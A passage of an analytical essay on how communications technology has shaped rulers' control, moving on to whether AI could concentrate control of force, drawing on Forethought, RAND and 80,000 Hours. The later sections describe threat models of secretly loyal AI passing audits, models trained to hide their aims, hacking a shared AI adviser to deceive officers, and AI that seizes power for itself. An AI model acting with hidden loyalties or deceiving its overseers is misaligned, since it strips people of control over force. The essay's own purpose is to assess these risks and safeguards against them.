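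Here a ruler did speak directly to an officer far below him, and it mattered a great deal. Remer's immediate superiors were telling him that Hitler was dead, and without the telephone he might have believed them for hours. However, the teletype had carried the plotters' orders to Paris as reliably as it later carried Hitler's. Anyone who could get a message into the system could use it, at least until somebody contradicted him. Remer was also a committed Nazi, so the call only had to convince him that Hitler was alive, not persuade him to obey.

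### Soldiers who heard the other side

On the night of 21 April 1961, a group of French generals who wanted to keep Algeria French seized Algiers. They controlled the city's radio station and some of the army's best professional units, but most French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts waiting to go home.

On 23 April President Charles de Gaulle, wearing his general's uniform, spoke on television and radio and forbade French soldiers to carry out the generals' orders. Many conscripts heard him on small battery-powered transistor radios, which had recently become cheap enough for a private to own. Some refused to cooperate with officers who supported the putsch, or got in their way. The putsch collapsed over the next three days, and people nicknamed it the battle of the transistors.

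De Gaulle reached the lowest ranks without going through their commanders, as Speer had described. But this led soldiers to disobey their commanders, because they now had two sets of orders and had to decide which was lawful. In terms of the ten-unit example, each conscript learned from the broadcast what he should do and that every other conscript had heard the same thing.

The nickname slightly overstates the radios' role. Many commanders had refused to join before de Gaulle spoke, and the generals had little support in mainland France and few ways to feed and pay an army that Paris had cut off. The broadcast would have achieved much less if the soldiers had agreed with the generals.

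In Turkey on 15 July 2016, officers attempting a coup used a WhatsApp group to report troop movements, pass on orders and ask one another for help. They also sent soldiers to the state broadcaster and made a presenter read out their statement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday when the coup began, appeared by video call on a private news channel, whose presenter held her phone up to the camera. He asked people to go into the streets. Mosques repeated the appeal over their loudspeakers, and it was also sent out by text message. By morning the coup had failed, and more than 240 people on the government's side had died.

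Both sides had fast, cheap, direct communication. The plotters' WhatsApp group was arguably better for directing units, because it carried reports as well as orders. Erdoğan's call was better for telling the whole country at once that he was free and still in office, but it would have done him little good without supporters prepared to stand in front of tanks and senior commanders who stayed loyal. Investigators recovered messages from the WhatsApp group, and these became part of the case against the plotters.

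Erdoğan's government had tried to block Twitter and YouTube two years earlier. A ruler may try to shut down a communication channel during one crisis and then need it during a later one.

### Weapons that reached rulers first

These cases do not settle whether new technology has tended, on balance, to help rulers more than the people they rule. The best statistical evidence concerns weapons. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) starts from the common view that countries become more democratic as they grow richer, and adds that the technical progress behind that growth also gives rulers new means of repression. The outcome therefore depends on whether the wealth or the means of repression arrive first.

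Hariri and Wingender collected data on the spread of 29 military technologies and compared it with democratisation in all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. The technologies fall into six groups, which ScienceBlog lists as small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters. Some of the information was hard to find, and in the acknowledgements of *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* they thank two people at an Australian small-arms museum for working out when countries acquired assault rifles.

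According to Scientia, autocracies were much less likely to become democratic with time and rising income when their rulers had advanced weapons. But a simple comparison would have proved little, because rulers who were already secure may have bought more weapons. Hariri and Wingender needed variation in weapons that a ruler had not chosen, so they used geography. They predicted each country's arsenal from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearer countries because weapons tend to spread between countries that are close together.

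In a simplified version with two foreign countries, one is 500 kilometres away and has 20 of the technologies, and the other is 2,000 kilometres away and has five. Weighting by the inverse of distance makes the nearer country count four times as much, so the prediction is (4 × 20 + 5)/5, or 17. The ruler did not choose that number, so if countries with high predictions democratise less often, weapons are a plausible cause. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrument.

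Hariri and Wingender found that the weapons spread from western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, and that this impeded democratisation around the world. Western European rulers had muskets to use against their subjects at a stage of development when later autocrats could buy machine guns. Wingender called the work the first scientific study to show that access to weapons has a systematic, measurable effect on democratisation (University of Copenhagen, 2023).

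Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, tested how fragile the result was. The original index weights all technologies equally, regardless of age. They gave older technologies less weight, so that in 2000 a weapon adopted in 1900 counted a hundredth as much as one adopted in 1999. The estimates barely changed, although some became less statistically certain and the instrument became weaker. Dropping any one country, decade or region also made little difference.

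Sen and colleagues had more doubts about the instrument, which is valid only if neighbours' weapons affect a country's chance of democratising solely through that country's own weapons. If neighbours' weapons are also associated with more war or trade, those might be holding democracy back instead. Hariri and Wingender had found no sign of such links. Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument at random a thousand times. For national income, trade and military disputes, almost none of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the one in the actual data, and for wars between states, 21 did. The links may therefore be real. Rebuilding the instrument for each shuffle would have been a better test, but Sen and colleagues lacked the computing time, so their result is a reason for caution rather than a refutation.

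The finding may not fully carry over to communications. Weapons change the fourth step, in which units act, while a telegraph changes the steps around it. Weapons and communications equipment also differ in who can buy them. An opposition party cannot get attack helicopters by waiting for the price to fall, whereas French conscripts could afford transistor radios within a few years of their invention. A ruler's lead in weapons can therefore last for generations, while a lead in communications may last only until the equipment becomes cheap. AI systems seem to fall in between, because anyone can use a chatbot but only a government can connect one to the identity-card database and the police.

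### When every decision goes to the capital

Faster communication can also leave the centre with more work than it can do. A governor who would wait two months for a reply has to decide most things himself, and his superiors have to let him. Once a reply can come the same day, he has a reason to ask about everything, because he can then show that he had permission if things go wrong.

Suppose each of the five rulers can settle 60 questions in a ten-hour day, at ten minutes a question, so together they can settle 300. If each of the 200 stations sends one question a day, the rulers can answer them all with time to spare. If each sends two, 100 of the 400 questions go unanswered each day. After 30 days the backlog is 3,000 questions, or ten days' work. A new question still reaches the capital in a second, but it then waits ten days for an answer, which offsets some or all of the time saved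 by not sending a rider.

In general, if λ questions arrive each day and the centre can settle μ of them, the wait after *t* days is

(λ − μ)*t*/μ

whenever λ is larger than μ. The speed of the telegraph does not appear in the expression. A faster line helps only if it leaves λ alone, and it usually doesn't.

A ruling group that can't answer every question from its stations has several options, each with a drawback. It can let questions wait, in which case local commanders either do nothing or act without permission. It can hire staff to answer, but those staff then exercise much of the power the group was trying to keep. It can issue general rules, which will fit some towns badly. Or it can tell the stations to stop asking, which returns the governor to the position he was in before the telegraph.

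A regime that insists on deciding everything centrally is likely to be slowest in a crisis, when the number of questions jumps. This overload comes from centralising successfully, so it would limit central control even if every subordinate were perfectly loyal.

### Where the comparison understates AI

The overload problem is the main reason to think that AI could do more for a ruling group than the telegraph did. The telegraph increased the number of questions that reached the centre, but not the number the centre could settle. Software that answers questions also increases the number that can be settled. In the example, a filter that settled a quarter of the 400 daily questions would remove the backlog.

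The other steps differ in a similar way. If the pharmacist has left town, a telegraph still delivers the order for his arrest to the wrong station, and people at both ends have to correct the mistake. Automated tasking could redirect the order and check the officers' report afterwards.

AI also removes the trade-off between the telephone, which allows individual instructions and replies, and the broadcast, which reaches everyone at once. The five could not spend 167 days telephoning 100,000 officers, but a language model could send each officer a separate instruction and read every reply. That is closer to Speer's description of commands reaching the lowest ranks than anything Hitler had.

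The telegraph clerks at both ends also read any message that was not in code, and some of them, like Talat, belonged to the opposition. A central system that wrote and routed its own orders would need fewer such people, but it would still need administrators, who could read its logs.

One difference works against the ruler, because AI agents can go beyond their orders and a telegraph could not.

### Where the comparison overstates AI

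More heavily wired countries, if anything, tended to have weaker dictatorships, which suggests that telephones and radio were not enough to produce obedience. In the 1930s the United States had far more telephones per person than Germany, and Germany had far more than the Soviet Union. Germany's network changed little between 1932, when the country was still a republic, and 1934, when it was a dictatorship. The changes were in who governed, which parties and courts could stop them, and what happened to people who objected.

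*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes the dominant twentieth-century model of dictatorship as one based on fear, in which rulers killed or imprisoned thousands of people. Spreading that fear required organisations and large numbers of willing people. The Nazi Party had around eight million members by the end of the war, and its wardens watched individual blocks of flats. The telephone made it quicker to report a neighbour, but the Gestapo, the secret police, still depended heavily on ordinary citizens being willing to do so.

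AI could plausibly take over some of the work of the wardens and informers, which the machines of the time were too limited to do. Cameras and phone records already do part of the watching. But a party also recruited people, rewarded them and gave them reasons to think that the regime would last. Talat's new governors, for example, came from the party. If officers had no such reasons, a system that sent them flawless instructions would be relying on fear alone, or on machines that could make the arrests themselves.

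Opponents would have AI too. The conscripts' radios and Erdoğan's video call worked because the coup plotters could not shut every channel. A modern government may be better at shutting channels than the Algiers generals were, since it can cut mobile networks or slow down particular apps. But doing so makes its own officers' phones less useful and alerts everyone who loses their connection that something is wrong.

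### What the cases can predict

The historical cases suggest that a ruling group that gets faster reports will probably make more decisions itself and replace reluctant officials sooner, and that ambitious subordinates will use the same system to show their zeal. They also suggest that in a crisis both sides will try to send messages through whatever network the armed units trust. If the ruling group has not secured that network, its opponents may send orders over the group's own equipment, as the plotters against Hitler did for a few hours in 1944.

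These cases are much weaker evidence of how large the effects were. We can't measure how much the telegraph added to the Soviet terror, because we can't compare it with the same terror carried out without telegraphs. A list of famous crises will also tend to leave out the cases in which central control worked best. We remember the transistor radios in Algiers because the putsch failed, but governments must often have used a telegram to transfer a doubtful colonel to another province, with no result that a historian would notice.

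In each case, a person received the message and chose what to do next, whether that was a governor in Aleppo, a major in Berlin or a conscript in a barracks. So the cases also can't show what happens when a machine decides. If software makes that choice only at headquarters, we can still learn something from them about the officers who receive the order, but the history of the telegraph, telephone and radio has no precedent for software replacing the officers too.

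## The argument that AI could concentrate control of force, and its objections

The most serious argument about AI and political power is that software could replace the people who have always been at the other end of a ruler's telegram or telephone call. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a detailed account of it. Applied to repression, the argument has five premises:

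1. A ruler today needs many people to direct and apply force, and some of them may refuse.
2. AI systems will become able to do those people's work.
3. Governments and armies will use AI systems in their place.
4. The systems will obey one person or a small group, even against the law.
5. Nobody outside the group will be able to stop it or undo what it does.

If all five are true, a few people can direct the whole of a state's force without anybody else's agreement.

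The arrests of 1937 and the failed martial law in Seoul support the first premise. The other four are predictions. Forethought's report states that AI would add much to the risk of a coup only if it went far beyond what existed in April 2025. The report describes systems that outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and robots that could fully replace soldiers. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that part of that gap has since narrowed, though searching flats and guarding prisoners still require people.

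The fourth premise can come true with much simpler technology. The filter that answers 10,000 questions a day for the invented country's headquarters is already controlled by whoever can edit its settings, whether or not the edit is legal.

### Three versions

People who worry that AI could concentrate power fear different outcomes, so an objection that refutes one version of the argument may not apply to another.

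| Version | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | AI replaces soldiers, police and officials, so the ruling group needs nobody | All five premises, with machines well beyond today's |
| Moderate | The group needs fewer people, and many of those who used to delay or object are gone | The second, third and fourth premises for desk work only, much of which AI can already do |
| Gradual | Citizens lose the economic and political weight that made rulers listen to them | AI that does most paid work, but no plot |

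In the strong version of the argument, even the people who helped the ruler take power become unnecessary. Stead and Hobbs call this "unitary leadership" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Heads of state have always depended on generals, spy chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, as Erich Mielke helped to remove Honecker. A ruler whose machines did those people's jobs would not face that threat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could make dictatorships more stable and turn democracies authoritarian.

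In the moderate version, the police remain in place. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose three in ten shops in the invented country have made a mistake on their tax returns, and inspectors have time to check one return in a hundred. Software that read every return would give the government lawful grounds to prosecute three in ten of the shopkeepers who fund the opposition, perhaps including the pharmacist. The government could leave its own supporters alone. Sania and colleagues argue that AI systems extend the reach of authoritarian practices like this, lower their cost and make it harder to see who is responsible, but do not originate them.

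The gradual version of the argument, often called gradual disempowerment, starts with government revenue. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets out this argument. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and reasonably content, because citizens do the work and pay the taxes. If workers provide 90 per cent of a government's revenue, a strike by a third of them costs it 30 per cent. If AI companies come to provide 80 per cent and workers 20, the same strike costs it about 7 per cent. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to become less accountable.

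The gradual version of the argument does not by itself put force in a few hands, because a government that no longer needs its taxpayers can still need its police. Not needing taxpayers does remove one reason for restraint. 80,000 Hours thinks strikes and uprisings would lose their effect entirely only if both military and economic activity were automated. Nobody knows when that might happen. In a survey of leading AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance of it automating every occupation only by 2116. The two questions sound similar but the answers are 69 years apart, so the survey is a poor guide to dates.

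### Why machines might obey so few people

Forethought describes three ways in which a small group could end up with AI systems that serve it alone.

Singular loyalty means that a system openly obeys one person or small group above laws and institutions. This can happen without anyone intending a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, but no one settles which comes first when they conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Forethought also notes that today's military AI only follows instructions, and the human operator judges whether they are legal. To stop a coup, an autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that his order was lawful. Officers may well be reluctant to buy such a system.

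A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. In Forethought's scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the one after it. Years later an army buys secretly loyal drones from the company, and they pass the army's tests. In demonstrations, researchers have already trained models that hide their aims. Forethought concedes that the deception is so far crude and easy to find, and that inserting it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. Detection methods should also improve, although auditors might still fail if the company withheld its training data or had much better AI than they did.

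A ruling group already in office has little use for secret loyalties in AI systems, because it can order systems built to obey it. It has more reason to fear such loyalties. The five people in the invented country, for example, might discover that their police drones obey the supplier instead.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. Training costs may leave only the richest companies in the field, and a government might merge those into a single project. Within a company or ministry, leaders can demand a version without safeguards and deny it to everyone else. If AI also takes over AI research, few other people will need access.

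In one of Forethought's scenarios, which requires no robots, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers with exclusive access to hacking tools break into it and use it to tell the officers that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This resembles the way coup plotters gather the generals in one room, but it might work better, because each officer would know that his colleagues use the same adviser and would expect them to have received the same advice. The deception could still fail if an officer telephoned a friend to check.

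### Counting the people who must agree

Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, on 26 January 2026, a month before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies have legitimate uses for autonomous weapons but worries about too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He has in mind AI that outperforms the most capable people at work lasting days or weeks, so his concern belongs to the strong version of the argument.

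Amodei has a stake in how people see AI. According to The Decoder, critics including the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win regulation that would hurt its competitors, which Amodei denies. He is also one of the few people whose power worries him. Fortune (2026) reports that he is uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power has concentrated in AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

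*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure whether there are "too few fingers". It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of people whose agreement is enough to make an institution act. It is minimal if it stops being enough when any one member drops out. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who or what is in them.

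Suppose mass arrests in the invented country require the agreement of the leader and three of five regional commanders. The smallest decisive coalition has four people, and there are ten ways to choose the three commanders. The leader then replaces commanders one at a time with AI systems that always obey him.

| Automated commands | People needed to act | Possible minimal coalitions | Commanders needed to block |
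|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (the leader and three of five) | 10 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 3 (the leader and two of four) | 6 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 2 (the leader and one of three) | 3 | All 3 |
| 3 | 1 (the leader) | 1 | Impossible |

Blocking the arrests always takes three commanders, but each automated command leaves one fewer who could refuse. Once two commands are automated, the leader needs only one of the remaining three commanders. He can approach whichever is most ambitious or most frightened, and the other two cannot stop him. Once a third command is automated, the remaining commanders cannot block the arrests even if they all refuse. An automated command has the same effect here as a keyholder whom the leader appointed, so each additional one makes an abusive order more likely to go ahead.

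The result depends on who is counted. If a single team of technicians keeps both automated commands running and might refuse, the leader needs the team's chief as well as a commander, so the smallest coalition has three people instead of two. Each human commander also needs soldiers who obey. The table also treats commanders as equals, though one whose troops surround the palace probably matters more than one on the coast.

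People can also lose control of decisions when the number of people deciding stays the same. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which people lose control. In the first, shown in the table, fewer people take part. In the second, AI systems join the deciding group as members. In the third, agenda control, AI determines which options people see. All five commanders might keep their posts and their votes, but if software drafts the plans and offers only a choice between arresting the opposition tonight and arresting it tomorrow, three votes for either option lead to the arrests. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three because people never learn about the options that AI leaves out.

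80,000 Hours imagines a similar outcome on a national scale, in a scenario where an AI company's executives never need to stage a coup. The company supplies the advice and security systems of a government council that controls military AI procurement. When the president proposes blocking the company's merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal is quietly dropped.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for dangerous decisions. In the example, a rule could count only human commanders and still require three to agree. With two commands automated, any one of the other three commanders could then block an abusive order, but could also block a legitimate one. If each approves 90 per cent of legitimate operations, independently of the others, only 73 per cent would go ahead, compared with 99 per cent when any three of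 five were enough. An army at war might not accept a rule that blocked so many legitimate operations.

The formal end point of the RAND model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. The leader in the table has reached that point for arrests but may still need a parliament to raise taxes. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was still developing audits to apply the model to real decisions, so RAND can't yet use it to show how close any government is to that point.

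### Power may stay spread out

80,000 Hours lists reasons why its fears may be wrong. There may be a low limit to how good AI can get at tasks such as persuasion and AI research. The people who now hold power, including voters and journalists in a democracy, will defend that power if they can tell what is happening. AI might even make government more open and direct democracy more practical.

The reply to this objection is mostly about speed. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar argued that checks and balances have evolved "over many centuries to work at human speeds" and may not carry over to AI. The concern has some merit, since Judge Lin needed almost six months to strike down one order against Anthropic. But checks can also work quickly, as when South Korea's lawmakers overruled their president in under three hours.

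This objection most weakens the strong version, which fails if machines never learn to do a soldier's or a jailer's work. The gradual version also depends on automation that may not come, and a government could respond to it by taxing AI companies and distributing the money. The objection is weaker against the moderate version, because a ministry could replace most of its headquarters staff with existing software, and only resistance from people who understood what they were losing would stop it.

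### Rivals may catch up

A small group has a decisive advantage only while others lack the same technology. Competitors might copy the best models or develop their own within months.

Forethought replies that a lead of months could matter a great deal. If AI did AI research ten times as fast as people do now, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A rival would also need enough computers to run a good model. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

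Even if all AI companies were equally capable, a private citizen such as a pharmacist would still have no police force. The spread of capabilities is therefore a strong objection to the argument about exclusive access but a weak one to the argument about singular loyalty, because a government's systems can obey one man however many other models exist. Forethought, which makes both arguments, says that a single leading project would make the danger significantly worse, but that having several would not remove it. The objection barely affects the moderate version of the argument. It rules out the routes in the strong version that rely on a private technological lead, such as hacking an army or secretly building a new one, but not the route in which a head of state persuades his own army to buy robots that obey him.

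### Citizens and institutions can coordinate too

The tools that help a ruler direct units could also help other people resist him. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes several. One would interview up to 300 people separately, work out where they agree, and propose a decision that most could accept. Another would let an oversight body check an agency's secret records without reading them all. AI would compare the records with the agency's public statements inside a sealed computer system and report only the discrepancies, such as a prison service claiming to hold 2,000 people but buying meals for 5,000.

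A confidential intermediary could also help the ten commanders whose obedience collapses once four refuse. Suppose seven of them would refuse an order if they were sure that three others would, but none will refuse first. Each could privately promise the intermediary to refuse on that condition. The intermediary would reveal nothing until it had four promises, and then tell all four commanders at once, so that none would have to expose himself alone.

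The commanders would need to trust the intermediary with their lives, because a ruler could run a fake one to discover who was disloyal. Forethought accepts that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist. It also warns that confidential tools could help people plot coups, for which the same four promises would be just as useful, and that the tools may reach wealthy users first. Overseers might need legislation to get new access to an agency's data, and they would find it much harder to check records that the agency is actively falsifying.

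This objection is strongest against the moderate version, in which the ruler still relies on people who can refuse. Helping them refuse together could undo much of what the ruler gained by watching them separately. The objection is weak against the strong version, because once six of the ten units are machines, the four human commanders can't stop them even if they coordinate perfectly. In the gradual version, the outcome depends on when voters organise. They can demand a permanent share of the new wealth while the government still needs their taxes, but they may have little to bargain with afterwards.

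### Every premise has to hold

An argument can have an unlikely conclusion even if each of its steps is likely. If we take the first premise as settled, and each of the other four has a 70 per cent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all of them are true is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 66 per cent, so someone would need to be very confident in each premise to find the conclusion likely.

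Forethought can answer that the fourth premise could come true through singular loyalty or secret loyalties, and that each makes the other more likely, since openly loyal AI could build the secretly loyal kind. Having more than one route raises the chance, but the routes are not independent, because they would all fail if AI did not become far more capable. Even a 24 per cent chance would be alarming for something this serious. The numbers are invented, though, and nobody has good estimates to replace them.

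*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, so the argument must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. On harm, 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that a ruler whom nobody could remove would have less reason to torture dissidents, since rulers repress people partly because they fear losing power. 80,000 Hours does not find this very comforting. Such a ruler might still act from spite or ideology, and nobody could stop him.

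People who doubt that such a concentration of power could be corrected usually argue that AI would remove the ways in which dictatorships end, because colleagues could not depose the ruler and software might go on applying his wishes after his death. Boudreaux adds that people might lose the skills they would need to take decisions back from AI, and that removing it from thousands of institutions would be costly. These are reasons to expect correction to be hard, but they do not prove it impossible, since a machine army would still need spare parts.

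This weakens the strong version most, because that version depends on all the premises and its defenders often add that the result would be permanent. Stead and Hobbs's definition, for example, covers only disempowerment that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The moderate version is a much weaker claim. If a ruling group used AI to imprison its opponents for ten years and then lost power, the case would not meet that definition, but it would still confirm the moderate version. The gradual version also depends on fewer steps, although its defenders have to explain why voters would let it happen.

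### The ruler may lose control as well

A ruling group that replaces people with AI has to control the AI, which does not always follow instructions. 80,000 Hours suggests that this could protect everyone else, since people who want power may hesitate to use a system that might act against them.

An AI's unreliability would deter people from using it in a coup only if they could see the danger. Forethought agrees that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable. But a system that hid its aims might help them take power and then take it for itself. In the example of the five commanders, the leader needs nobody else once the third command is automated, provided the machines obey. If all three automated commands run on one model with its own aims, that model can block him by itself, which used to take three commanders.

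Citizens would gain nothing if a ruler lost control of the software directing his police. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is not always zero-sum, so several parties can lose it at once. Its example is less dramatic than a machine takeover. Three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' paid use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault in one company's models could disrupt many organisations at once. Similarly, if five people ran a country's police through AI software and it began ordering the wrong arrests, the five would have lost control of the police, but the people arrested would be no freer.

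This is a good objection to the strong version's claim that a particular group would stay in charge, but it gives little reason to expect power to remain with the public. It applies less to the moderate version, because a filter that sorts arrest requests has few chances to pursue aims of its own, though it can still make mistakes. In the gradual version, Moon and Boudreaux worry that people in general, including rulers, could lose control to AI, so the objection is part of their warning.

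### Safeguards may help another group

The last objection is that remedies that restrain one group can give another more power, and it applies whichever version is true. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the reverse problem, since restraining the government meant giving a company more say over the military.

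Suppose the invented country's parliament fears that an AI company is building secret loyalties into its models, and orders it to give the government complete copies for inspection. Inspectors might find the loyalties, but the five rulers would also have models they could retrain to obey them. Parliament could instead send auditors to examine the models on the company's premises, without taking copies, and report to parliament and a court. The five would then gain nothing they could use against the pharmacist. This safeguard would work only if the five did not control parliament or the court.

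Forethought recommends combining audits like these with several suppliers and limits on how many military AI systems one person can command. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. But it argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself and other powerful people would lose from the change. It also expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who would take an easy chance but would not spend years creating one.

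That is a reasonable assumption about an ambitious executive or general, but a less safe one about a head of state who already commands the police and has years to replace the people who could say no.
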